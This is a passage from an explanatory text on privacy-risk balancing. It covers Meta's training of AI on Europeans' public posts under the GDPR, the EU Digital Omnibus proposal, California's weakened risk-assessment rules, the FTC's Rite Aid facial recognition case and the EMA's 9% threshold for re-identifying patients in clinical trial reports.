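| Later uses of the model | Answering everyday questions | Finding out about somebody in the data |

If people's interests seem to outweigh the company's, the company can add safeguards that reduce the harm and then weigh again. Measures that the GDPR already requires don't count, so Meta can't claim credit for keeping its data secure. Removing names from posts before training might count, and so might letting people refuse without giving a reason. Regulators judge case by case whether the safeguards are good enough, so a company can't look up how much is enough.

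The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, apply the same test when a company copies text from other organisations' websites. The people who wrote that text often don't know it is being copied. Meta is better placed because it can tell its own users what it plans to do and let them refuse.

### The pause and the restart

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Users would have until 26 June to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*. The Vienna privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in eleven countries. The DPC also raised concerns with the company, and Meta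 then paused the plan in June, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*.

Meta announced on 14 April 2025 that it would start using public posts to train AI in Europe on 27 May. The Cologne judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, lists profile pictures, comments, Marketplace reviews and activity in public groups as examples of the data, and also mentions adults' exchanges with Meta's AI. The plan covered both past and future posts, as Malta's regulator, the IDPC, warned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025).

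Meta had changed the plan in the meantime. It had improved users' right to object and added technical measures to make people harder to identify, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). MLex's *Meta Platforms' 'responsive' AI model data protection measures* (2025) reported that the objection form was also easier to use. On 21 May the DPC described these improvements and asked Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards were working.

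The Data Protection Commission (DPC) did not formally approve the plan. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, interprets the DPC's statement in its commentary *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data* as implying no objection, including to Meta's reliance on legitimate interests. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the regulator's supervision of AI as a voluntary process that influences products before launch and is separate from formal inquiries.

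This approach let the DPC get Meta to change its plan before training on the data, which a fine several years later could not have done. But users got no formal decision to read or challenge, so outsiders can't tell how the DPC judged the balance or what would have made it object.

### The Cologne court's refusal

Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. It argued that Meta had not shown a legitimate interest, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*. It also argued that Meta was breaking the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter the same month, asking it to get users' consent and threatening a collective lawsuit.

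The court refused the injunction on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. *Urgent decision*, a report on the German technology news site heise, summarises the reasons. The court considered AI training a legitimate purpose. It had no doubt that the training required large amounts of data and that Meta could not reliably anonymise all of them, so it saw no less intrusive method that would be equally effective. It found that Meta's interest outweighed those of users, partly because users had known about the plan since 2024 and could object. Meta also did not appear, at first glance, to be unlawfully combining profiles from different services.

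The reasoning on necessity seems the weakest part. Training a language model takes a huge amount of text, but that doesn't mean the text has to come from Facebook. Other companies have built leading models without owning a social network, although they too use text from the web that contains personal data. Meta's better argument was that it wanted its models to understand Europe's languages, dialects and humour.

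Meta could also have asked users for consent. If it had 100 million users in the countries concerned and one in ten agreed, it would still have the posts of 10 million people. That might be enough to learn Portuguese slang, or it might not, especially for small languages or if the people who agreed were unlike the rest. Finding out would take an experiment, and the court had to decide within days.

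Regulators were also divided. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, had begun urgent proceedings to stop Meta, for at least three more months, from using Germans' data. At the Cologne hearing, however, Fuchs accepted that using data published after mid-2024 could be lawful. Older posts were the harder case, because somebody who joined Facebook in 2009 could not have expected their posts to train a chatbot. Hamburg dropped its proceedings a few days later so that European regulators could take a common approach.

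The ruling is final, but it concerned only an urgent application, and either side can still bring a full case. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from a Dutch foundation for lack of urgency and did not decide whether the training was lawful. No court appears to have ruled on Meta's training after a full trial.

### Who gains from the training

Meta and its users both gain a better product. One person's posts make almost no difference to the model, so a user who objects still gets nearly all of the benefit. This is an argument against requiring consent, because too few people may agree if they can use the model without contributing to it. The model could then be worse for everyone, including those who would have contributed if others had.

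The argument would be stronger for a medical database than for a commercial chatbot, whose profits go to Meta. It also doesn't apply to people who get no benefit. A woman without a Facebook account might appear in her cousin's public photos of a family wedding. She takes some risk, gains nothing and probably never receives a notice. She would have a good case under Fischhoff's test, which requires that the benefits outweigh the risks for each person, but in the GDPR's balance Meta considers her interests together with those of many other people.

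### Whether opting out is a real remedy

The Cologne court gave weight to the right to object, so it matters how well that right works. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 users don't want their posts used for training. If half of them read Meta's notice and a third of those complete the form, 50 people object. Meta then trains on the posts of 250 people who would have refused if it had asked them. A small number of objections is therefore poor evidence that few people mind.

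A person who objects may still be in the data through other people's posts, as the wedding guest is. Someone who has died or lost access to an old account can't easily object.

The GDPR gives people a right to object to any operation based on legitimate interests. Normally, they must give reasons from their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue. By the EDPB's reasoning, Meta should get credit only for what it offers beyond this, such as accepting objections without reasons or leaving people enough time to object before training starts. By that standard, an easier objection form is a modest improvement, because it makes an existing right more usable but doesn't help the 150 people in the example who never read the notice.

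### What happens to the data after training

A language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word in its training text well. Meta can later delete a post from Facebook, but it can't find the post in the weights and remove it, because the post's influence is spread over numbers that also reflect millions of other posts. Most posts leave no recognisable trace, but models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them.

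According to the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, removing sensitive data that a model has memorised might mean re-engineering the model. In that case the company could leave the data in, provided that it stops the model from revealing them. A filter can help with this, but the company has to anticipate how people might get around it. An objection that arrives after training therefore mainly helps when the company trains its next model. If the company has published the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, it can't recall other people's copies.

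If a company trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB says regulators can impose proportionate measures, up to ordering the company to erase the model. But if the company makes the model anonymous, the EDPB thinks the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract a person's data from it, or obtain the data through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. This is logical, since an anonymous model is very unlikely to expose anyone's data. It also means that a company could get the balance between its interests and people's rights wrong, pay a fine and keep the model.

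This makes a challenge hard to time. Nobody can point to any harm before training, as the consumer organisation found in Cologne, and any harm that becomes evident afterwards is much harder to undo.

### How anyone could show that the balance had failed

Datatilsynet could reject Norway's first app partly because it had figures, such as take-up below 14% when the plan was for 60%. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for Meta. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025) explained that the company's October 2025 report to the DPC was to assess the safeguards. That report could have provided some figures, but the DPC doesn't seem to have released it.

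Meta could test parts of the balance by training two small models, one with European posts and one without, and comparing how well they understand Danish jokes or questions about Lisbon. If they performed almost equally well, the posts would not be necessary, and Meta would fail the second condition before anyone had to weigh privacy against profit.

Researchers could also test whether the model gives away personal data. Suppose they choose 10,000 people at random from the training data, try to extract something private about each of them, and fail every time. A standard statistical approximation, the rule of three, gives an upper bound on the true rate with 95% confidence:

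upper bound = 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

If 100 million people are in the data, up to 30,000 of them could still be exposed, even though the test found nobody. A cleverer attacker might find more. The EDPB has not given a number for what counts as "insignificant", so it is unclear whether 30,000 people out of 100 million would qualify. A regulator could set a number for this narrow purpose, for example by requiring a test large enough to show that the rate is below one in a million. By the same rule, that would take 3 million attempts without a success, which would be a lot of work for a person but is feasible for software.

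Harm that doesn't involve extraction is much harder to test. If people post less because they dislike the idea of training Meta's AI, the loss is real, but it would be difficult to distinguish from a drop in posting that has other causes.

### The Digital Omnibus

Meta's case depended on general wording in the GDPR, which dates from 2016. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rule specifically for AI as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI "where appropriate", unless another law requires consent or people's rights override the company's interest. Companies would have to provide safeguards, including more transparency and an unconditional right to object.

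The proposal would keep the balancing test but add guidance on how to conduct it. Under that guidance, companies should consider whether their interest benefits society and the people whose data they use, for example because the data help to detect and remove bias. This would bring the GDPR closer to the weighing of benefits that Polonetsky, Tene and Jerome wanted, with the same danger that companies will exaggerate those benefits.

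The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded with a joint opinion in February 2026. According to the EDPS's press release, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), they thought the provision unnecessary because the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis in some cases. They did not reject it outright, and Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that they suggested improvements to the assessment and the right to object. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed the provision because it feared that a special rule for AI would make large-scale reuse of data look legitimate from the start.

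The Council, which represents the member states, changed its mind twice.

| Date in 2026 | Council text | Rule on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 February | First compromise | Kept as Article 88c |
| 15 April | Second compromise | Removed |
| September | Leaked draft from the Irish Presidency | Restored as Article 88bis |
| 21 October | Agreed negotiating position | Kept as Article 88bis |

In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the removal, which lasted about five months. The European teachers' unions then objected to the leaked draft in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), but the member states adopted the rule in October.

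People disagree about what the October text would change. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies already rely on legitimate interests for AI training, and that the new article would mainly settle a legal dispute. Rudl (2026) likewise reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the existing Article 6 would remain the legal basis and that people could still object. The group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text goes much further, and that the profits of AI companies would in practice automatically outweigh users' rights.

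noyb probably overstates the legal effect if the balance in Article 6 still applies, but its point about safeguards is stronger. It says the Council's article refers only to the GDPR's ordinary right to object and to general duties that bind companies already. If so, the Commission's unconditional right to object is gone, and with it a safeguard that would have gone beyond existing law. A company would have more certainty that its training is legitimate, and would owe people less in return for it. The burden of argument could shift as well. At present the company has to show why its interest isn't overridden, but with AI named in the law, users and consumer groups might find themselves having to show why it is.

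*Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, in which 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry, but these are people who would apply the rule and might be expected to welcome a simpler one.

None of this is law as of December 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). Parliament, Council and Commission then have to negotiate a common text. Until they do, a company that wants to train AI on Europeans' posts without consent has to meet the same three conditions as Meta did, and the company itself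 still makes the first judgment on whether it meets them.

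## California's rule on risks that outweigh benefits

Under the GDPR, a company that relies on its legitimate interests to process personal data has to stop if people's interests override its own. California nearly adopted a broader rule of this kind. For about 20 months, drafts of its new privacy regulations prohibited high-risk data operations if the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits. The final regulations, which took effect in January 2026, make stopping such operations only the "goal" of a risk assessment.

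The rule comes from Proposition 24, a ballot measure that California voters approved in November 2020. It extended the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and created a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). One clause, reprinted in CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), directs the agency to make businesses assess operations that pose a significant risk to consumers. Businesses must weigh the benefits to themselves, consumers, other stakeholders and the public against the risks, "with the goal of restricting or prohibiting the processing" if the risks are greater.

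Voters approved a decision rule that sets no numerical limit on risk, much like the rule that the health agency should not choose an option whose expected net benefit is below zero. But the clause doesn't specify who should do the restricting. It could mean that the assessment should lead businesses to drop plans whose risks outweigh their benefits, or that California's privacy agency should forbid those plans. The agency's early drafts forbade them.

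### From "shall not" to a goal

| Version | If risks outweigh benefits | What the business had to record about the weighing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 draft | It "shall not process" the data | Benefits; size and likelihood of each harm; how and why it reached its conclusion |
| December 2023 draft | It "shall not process" the data | The same, plus expected profit from selling data, if it could estimate this |
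| March 2024 draft and November 2024 proposal | It "must not process" the data | Benefits, harms and their causes; expected profit "when possible" |
| April 2025 staff changes | Ban apparently unchanged | Estimate of profit dropped |
| May 2025 text and final regulations | "The goal of a risk assessment is restricting or prohibiting" it | Nothing about benefits or harms |

The weighing became weaker well before the ban disappeared. One option in the September 2023 draft would have required assessments to state the size and likelihood of both benefits and harms, which is nearly everything needed to calculate expected net benefit. CPPA's *Revised Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023) dropped that option. In the March 2024 draft, the CPPA (2024) also removed the requirement to state the size and likelihood of harms and the duty to explain the conclusion. It changed the section's heading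 from "Restriction" to "Prohibition", which made the ban sound stricter even though it had become harder to check. CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), the formal proposal, kept the removals and the new heading.

The agency dropped the ban itself between 4 April and 9 May 2025. CPPA's *Explanation of Modified Text of Proposed Regulations* (2025) lists the changes staff made for the April board meeting, and the section with the ban is not on the list. At that meeting Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, objected that parts of the rules might compel businesses to speak, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. The board did not vote on his motion, according to Wilson Sonsini's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025), but staff agreed to look into the problem. On 1 May the board voted unanimously to send out a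 revised text, and CPPA's *Notice of Modifications to Text of Proposed Regulations* (2025), dated 9 May, lists the section among those changed.

The agency made no further substantive changes. Its board adopted the regulations on 24 July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September.

### Why the agency dropped the ban

In its final statement of reasons, the CPPA says it changed the section to state the goal "as stated in the CCPA", so that businesses could find the goal and the requirements in one place. By this explanation, the edit only made the regulations clearer.

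That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because a business that could not lawfully go ahead under the old text now can. The new section follows the ballot measure's wording more closely, but other parts of the final rules moved away from it. The measure requires businesses to give the agency regular assessments that include "identifying and weighing the benefits" against the risks. Under the final rules, the agency does not receive that weighing.

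In Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs offer another explanation, that the agency probably wanted to avoid a constitutional challenge. A government can usually require a company to report facts, such as how many people's data it holds, but it has less power to require an opinion, such as whether the company's own product does more harm than good. The concern was realistic, because in August 2024 a federal appeals court had upheld an injunction against part of a California law on children's online safety. The court held that the law probably violated the First Amendment by making companies report on how their services might expose children to harmful content.

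This argument explains the missing paperwork well but the missing ban less well. A rule against selling location histories restricts what a company does with data, and the company can obey it without expressing an opinion. But a regulator would struggle to enforce a ban based on weighing benefits against risks without paperwork showing how the business had weighed them. The lawyers also welcome the change because it protects a business's "subjective business judgment" from second-guessing by the government. That is an objection to the ban itself, and it would apply to almost any rule that depends on comparing benefits with risks.

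### Which operations need an assessment

Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) counts six kinds of operation for which a business must complete an assessment before it starts:

- selling personal data, or sharing them for targeted advertising
- handling sensitive data, apart from routine uses such as payroll
- using automated technology, with no human involvement, to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan
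- inferring things like performance or health from systematic observation of employees, students or applicants
- inferring such things from someone's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or a place of worship
- training technology to make significant decisions, or to recognise faces or emotions

If the weather company from the NIST example sold its users' location histories, it would need an assessment on two grounds, because it would be selling personal data and because precise location counts as sensitive data. Earlier drafts also covered the training of large language models, profiling in public places and a company's use of its own customers' data to target advertising, but the agency removed these.

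### What the business has to do

The business must consider any benefits to itself, consumers, other stakeholders and the public. It may not describe a benefit in generic terms such as "improving our service". The weather company would have to explain what the money from the sale pays for, or how the city's buses would improve.

The company no longer has to estimate its profit. Staff told the board in April 2025 that they had cut this requirement "to simplify implementation", but the final statement of reasons calls it "duplicative" because the business must identify its benefits anyway. A company can identify a benefit without stating how large it is, so the requirement did add information. Profit was also probably the easiest figure in the assessment to estimate, and a reader who knew that the sale brought in $40,000 might judge the risk to a million users very differently from one who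 knew only that it was profitable.

The business must then put part of the assessment into a written "risk assessment report". The report covers the purpose, the kinds of data, how the operation works, the safeguards and whether the business will go ahead. It also names the people who supplied information and those who reviewed or approved the assessment, except lawyers who gave legal advice. One reviewer must have the authority to take part in deciding whether to start the operation. The report need not include the operation's benefits or its harms to privacy.

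| When | What the business must do |
| --- | --- |
| Before a new operation starts | Complete the assessment |
| Within 45 days of a material change | Update it |
| At least every three years | Review it |
| By 31 December 2027 | Assess operations that were already running when the rules took effect |
| By 1 April 2028 | Send the agency its first filing, for 2026 and 2027 |
| Every 1 April after that | Send a filing on any assessments since the last one |
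| Within 30 days of a request | Give the report to the agency or the state's attorney general |

The regular filing lists the number of assessments for each kind of operation, the categories of data involved and a contact. A member of the executive team also attests, under penalty of perjury, that the business conducted its assessments and that the information is true. The attestation, quoted in Mondaq's *Preparing for CCPA's Proposed Article 10 Risk Assessments and Certification Mandates*, does not cover what the assessments concluded. An earlier version would have required an executive to certify that they had reviewed, understood and approved every assessment.

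The agency also narrowed its definition of a material change, which requires a business to update its assessment. The earlier drafts included a fall in benefits, but now only new harms, greater risks or weaker safeguards count. A California business whose operation lost most of its usefulness, as Norway's first contact-tracing app did, could wait for its regular three-year review.

### Going ahead when the risks are greater

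Suppose the weather company concludes that selling location histories to an insurer would do more harm than good, and sells them anyway. The November 2024 text would have made the sale illegal. In the final text, the section on the goal of an assessment specifies no consequence for doing so, and the company has not broken the rules on risk assessments as long as it carried out an assessment.

The agency is also unlikely to find out that the company itself thought the sale harmful. The company's filing would include the assessment in its total, and the executive could truthfully sign the attestation. If the agency asked for the report, it would learn that the company sells location histories to an insurer, with certain safeguards, and had decided to proceed, but not that the company had judged the sale harmful. A European controller in the same position would at least have to consult its regulator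 if the risk remained high despite the safeguards.

The CCPA separately requires a company's use of data to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected them, and users who gave their location to get a forecast probably did not expect an insurer to see it. The agency could bring a case on that basis, but it would have to do so without the company's own analysis. A cautious company also now has a reason to avoid writing down any unfavourable conclusion, because a court might later find it.

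The old ban was not as strong as it looked either. It applied whenever the risks outweighed the benefits, whatever the business had concluded, but businesses would have done the weighing first, and few would have reported that their own plans failed. In comments on the November 2024 text, Consumer Reports (2025), an American consumer organisation, asked the agency to give itself a formal way to contest businesses' assessments. Without that power, the ban would mainly have caught companies that were unusually honest or kept very incriminating records. But it would also have helped employees who wanted to stop a bad project, because "this is illegal" is a stronger argument than "this is contrary to the goal of our assessment".

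### What the rules cost

The agency estimated that the May 2025 revisions would save Californian businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, 64% of the projected cost of the earlier draft. The two figures imply that the estimate fell from about $3.5 billion to about $1.3 billion:

earlier estimate = 2.25 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 3.5

These totals cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits and the rules on automated decisions, so the cost of the risk assessments alone is lower. Much of the saving came from the rules on automated decisions, whose projected cost fell by 83%. Jennifer Urban, who chairs the board, described those rules as "cut to the bone". Removing the ban probably saved businesses little on paperwork, since they have to compare risks and benefits either way.

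Business groups still thought the rules expensive. In comments on the revised text, published by the CPPA, the California Association of Realtors warned that audits and risk assessments could cost each business tens of thousands of dollars and that consumers would end up paying. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, had argued that the November 2024 draft exceeded the agency's legal powers and interfered with work by the legislature and governor. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency to welcome its decision to narrow the rules on automated decisions. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2025) approved of the lighter burden in the May text.

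Whether an assessment is worth its cost depends on how often it changes a decision. Suppose each assessment costs $20,000, and one in ten finds that a plan would do $500,000 more harm than good. If every business that learns this drops its plan, an assessment prevents $50,000 of net harm on average, well above its cost. If only three in ten drop it, the average falls to $15,000 and the assessments cost more than they save. These figures are invented, and an assessment can also pay for itself by prompting better safeguards. But a ban on going ahead with such plans makes the assessments more valuable, so a regulator that removes the ban to cut costs can end up with a cheaper rule that is worse value for money.

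Privacy groups moved in the opposite direction from business groups. Winters (2023), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group in Washington, welcomed the draft rules in *Draft California Risk Assessment Regulations Are a Promising Start*. By June 2025, Consumer Reports (2025) was asking the agency to restore protections it had just removed, including a requirement to check whether technology that identifies or profiles people by their bodies works and whether it discriminates.

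### The federal unfairness test

A federal ban that depends on weighing already applies to most companies in every state. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against unfair business practices. Since 1994, its governing statute has defined a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

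The FTC does this weighing itself and has to prove its case, whereas in California the business judges its own plan. The FTC usually acts after people have been hurt, although it can act sooner if harm is likely.

The federal test also excludes the company's own profit, except where consumers or competition gain from it. Suppose the sale of location histories brings the weather company $4 million in profit, pays for improvements worth $1 million to users, and exposes them to an expected harm of $3 million. California's rule includes the profit, so the benefits total $5 million and exceed the harm. Under the federal test the benefits are only $1 million, so the sale is unfair unless users could reasonably have avoided the harm, for example because the app told them clearly about the sale and let them refuse.

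### Rite Aid's facial recognition

In December 2023 the FTC applied the test to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. When the system found a match, it alerted employees, who might follow the customer, order them to leave, search them or call the police.

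The system made thousands of false matches. In one case employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, the system reported the same suspect in more than 130 stores across the country over five days. False alerts were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and had filled its database with poor-quality images. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not told customers about the cameras, so customers had little chance of avoiding them.

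Rite Aid settled but disagreed with the allegations. It described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended more than three years earlier. The order banned it for five years from using facial recognition for security and made it delete the images and any algorithms built from them. It must also stop using any similar system in the future if it cannot control the risks to consumers.

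The benefit to weigh against these injuries was less theft, which might keep prices down or stores open. The complaint alleges that the benefits did not outweigh the harm but gives no figure for either. Figures weren't really necessary, because a system that often picks out the wrong person does little to prevent theft. The Rite Aid case gives little guidance on the harder situation, in which an accurate system catches many shoplifters and humiliates a few innocent customers a year.

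Rite Aid could have found the problem in advance with simple arithmetic. Suppose cameras scan a million visits, and 200 of them are by people in the database. The system recognises 90% of those people and wrongly matches only 0.1% of everyone else.

correct alerts = 200 × 0.9 = 180

false alerts = 999,800 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About 85% of the alerts would be wrong, even though the system wrongly flags only one innocent visitor in a thousand. A test in a few stores would have been enough to measure both rates.

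California's November 2024 proposal covered almost this exact situation. A business that used such a system to watch people in its stores would have had to report whether it had checked that the system worked and did not discriminate. The proposal gave the example of low-quality images causing false matches in facial recognition. The agency removed that requirement in May 2025, and testing is now only one of the safeguards that a business may consider. A pharmacy chain that installed the same cameras in California today would have to write an assessment, because face scans that identify people are sensitive data, but it could do so without testing how often the system was wrong.

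## A numerical limit on re-identification in health data

European and Californian rules leave organisations to judge when a risk is too high, but medicines regulators offer a numerical limit. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the EU, publishes the clinical trial reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. The reports are mostly statistics, but some passages describe individual patients, such as someone who had a heart attack during the trial. Companies must anonymise the reports before publication, and EMA advises them to keep the chance of re-identifying any patient at or below 0.09 (9%).

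The figure is a recommendation, and a company may choose another if it gives reasons. It is still more definite than anything in NIST's worksheets or the EDPB's template, because a company can compare its own result with the figure.

EMA publishes the reports so that other researchers can re-examine the evidence and companies can avoid repeating trials (EMA, *Clinical data publication*). Since May 2025, the policy has covered major new uses of existing medicines and all new medicines except generics and other near-copies (EMA, *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)*, 2025).

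Canada has a similar scheme, and Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* encourages the same 9% limit. The two regulators now share a form, which EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) explains. The company enters the initial risk, the target and the residual risk, which should be no higher than the target. EMA publishes the company's anonymisation report with the trial report, so outsiders can see how the company reached its result, whereas a business in California does not have to publish its weighing of benefits and risks.

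### One divided by the size of the group

The company first removes or replaces names, phone numbers and anything else that identifies a patient directly. It then lists the indirect identifiers, which are traits such as age, sex and place of treatment that differ between patients and that an outsider could know. A blood sugar reading doesn't count, because it changes all the time. Patients with the same indirect identifiers form a group. Someone who knows that a patient is in the group, and nothing more, has to guess which record is theirs:

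chance of re-identification = 1 ÷ size of the group

Suppose a 56-year-old woman takes part in a trial in Porto, and a neighbour who knows this looks for her record.

| What the report shows | Patients who match | Chance of picking her record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, 56, Porto | 3 | 33% |
| Woman, 50–59, Porto | 11 | 9% |
| Woman, 50–59, Portugal | 20 | 5% |

Replacing her age with a ten-year range enlarges the group from 3 to 11, and replacing the city with the country enlarges it to 20. Health Canada treats a group of 11 as meeting the limit of 0.09, although 1/11 is about 0.0909.

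Each step also removes information researchers could use. With ten-year age ranges, they can't see whether a side effect starts around menopause, and without places they can't tell whether one hospital treated it differently. EMA therefore recommends methods that preserve useful information. For example, a company can shift all of one patient's dates by the same random number of days, so a bleed nine days after the first dose still appears nine days after it.

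Health Canada rejects changes that a company can't justify, and advises against altering details that don't add to the risk. A company whose groups all have at least 11 members therefore has little reason to raise the minimum to 20. British nuclear operators, by contrast, have to keep reducing a risk that is already below the limit wherever that is reasonably practicable.

### The most exposed patient and the average patient

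A file usually contains groups of different sizes, so the company needs one figure for the whole file. The maximum risk is the risk to patients in the smallest group. The average risk is the mean of all patients' risks, which equals the number of groups divided by the number of patients.

*Sharing Clinical Trial Data*, a 2015 report by the US Institute of Medicine, has an appendix on these methods by Khaled El Emam and Bradley Malin, two specialists in de-identifying health data. In their example, 27 patients form 16 groups by sex and year of birth, so the average risk is 16/27, or 0.59. If the file shows the decade of birth instead of the year, 9 groups remain and the average falls to 0.33. But the maximum risk is still 1, because some patients, such as the only woman born in the 1940s, are alone in their group.

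In a larger file, the gap between the average and highest risk can be much wider. Suppose 990 of 1,000 patients are in ten groups of 99, and the other ten are each unique. There are then 20 groups, so the average risk is 20/1,000, or 2%, but anyone who knows a unique patient's traits can find that patient's record with certainty.

EMA advises companies to use the maximum risk for anything they publish, because an attacker who wants to embarrass the company only has to identify one patient and will probably choose the easiest. Companies can use the average risk for files that only approved researchers can use under a contract, though El Emam and Malin still want no group smaller than three.

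### The chance that somebody tries

The group calculation assumes that somebody tries to identify a patient. For the overall chance, the company multiplies two numbers:

chance of re-identification = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds

For published reports, Health Canada in effect sets the first number to 1, because nobody can control who reads them. For restricted files, El Emam and Malin consider three possibilities. A researcher might deliberately try to identify patients, an analyst might recognise someone they know, or the file might leak. They calculate the risk from each and use the largest.

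For leaks, they cite a 2012 survey in which 27% of healthcare organisations had suffered a data breach within the previous year. If the patients are in groups of three, the result is:

0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.09

A restricted file with groups of three can therefore have the same score as a published file with groups of 11, if the other two possibilities are less likely. Restricting access lets researchers see more detail at the same level of risk.

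The 9% limit assumes that someone tries to identify the patient, so it is also not the chance that a patient in a published report will come to harm. If people try to identify one patient in every thousand, the chance that they identify any particular patient is about 1 in 11,000. Nobody knows how often people try, so the cautious assumption is that they always do.

Companies have more freedom in deciding who counts as part of the group. Health Canada lets them count the patients in the trial, the patients in similar trials, or all patients in an area. Suppose the trial includes two 56-year-old women from Porto, and 40 women of that age in the city have the disease. The risk is 50% if the company counts only trial patients and 2.5% if it counts all patients in the city. The larger count is right only if outsiders can't find out who took part, and El Emam and Malin give cases where they can,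 such as when patients discuss the trial online. The company has to name its choice on the form, so readers can at least challenge it.

### Where 0.09 comes from

EMA bases its limit of 0.09 on the Institute of Medicine's report and on earlier public releases of health data. Statistical agencies have long withheld table entries that cover too few people. El Emam and Malin found minimum group sizes of 3, 5, 11, 20 and 25. Five is the most common, and 11 comes from American practice. A minimum group size of 11 gives a limit of one in 11, or about 0.09.

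Precedent shows that agencies accepted a figure, but not that it kept patients safe. The precedents also disagree. Official recommendations included minimums of only 3 for data on HIV and 5 for data on abortion, so some of the most sensitive records had the least protection. El Emam and Malin acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, part of the same government as Health Canada, states in its *Privacy Implementation Notice 2020-03* (2020) that no minimum suits all releases.

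The precedents don't clearly favour groups of 11 either. El Emam and Malin suggest groups of at least 20, or a maximum risk of 0.05, for data that anybody can use without restrictions or tracking. EMA's readers have to accept terms that forbid re-identification, which might justify a weaker limit, but EMA also tells companies to assume that a public release has no safeguards. A stricter limit would, however, remove more information. In one public file of Canadian hospital stays, a limit of 0.05 meant removing diagnosis codes from up to 20% of the records.

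The best argument for the number is that it gives everyone a common standard. *Biomedical Data Identifiability in Canada and the European Union* (Bernier and Knoppers, 2021) proposes maximum thresholds so that the law can judge by measurement whether data are anonymous. Two companies using the same threshold are less likely to reach opposite conclusions about the same file. This is a good reason to have a number, but it would support 0.05 or 0.2 just as well.

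Companies were slow to use the numerical limit. Only 1 of the 11 sets of reports that EMA published in 2021 relied on a calculated risk, according to Parexel, a company that runs clinical trials. Companies can instead rate the risk in words, such as "low", but they now have to explain on the form why they didn't calculate it.

### The same limit for every illness

EMA recommends the same limit of 0.09 for a hay fever trial and an HIV trial. Suppose being identified would do $100 of harm to a hay fever patient and $50,000 of harm to an HIV patient, who might lose a job. With groups of 11, the expected harm from each attempt at identification is about $9 for the hay fever patient and $4,500 for the HIV patient. The HIV patient would need to be in a group of 5,500 people to reduce the expected harm to $9.

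El Emam and Malin recommend a more flexible method. They would lower the threshold if the data are sensitive, disclosure could cause serious injury, or the patients had not agreed to share their data. They would raise it if the recipient has good security and no motive to identify anyone. EMA mentions similar factors but suggests one figure for all published reports. The form includes a question about whether any details needed special consideration because they were sensitive, such as drug use, but the recommended target stays the same.

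The benefit of the research is not among these factors. This omission matters most for rare diseases. Groups of 11 allow up to 100 combinations of age, sex and place in a trial with 1,100 patients, but only three in a trial with 40, so the company running the smaller trial may have to hide nearly all of the patients' personal characteristics. Doctors who rarely see the disease may have the most to learn from those details. EMA asks companies to take special care with small trials, and a company could argue for a higher threshold, but would find no guidance on how much extra risk a valuable study justifies.

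### "Very small" risk in the United States

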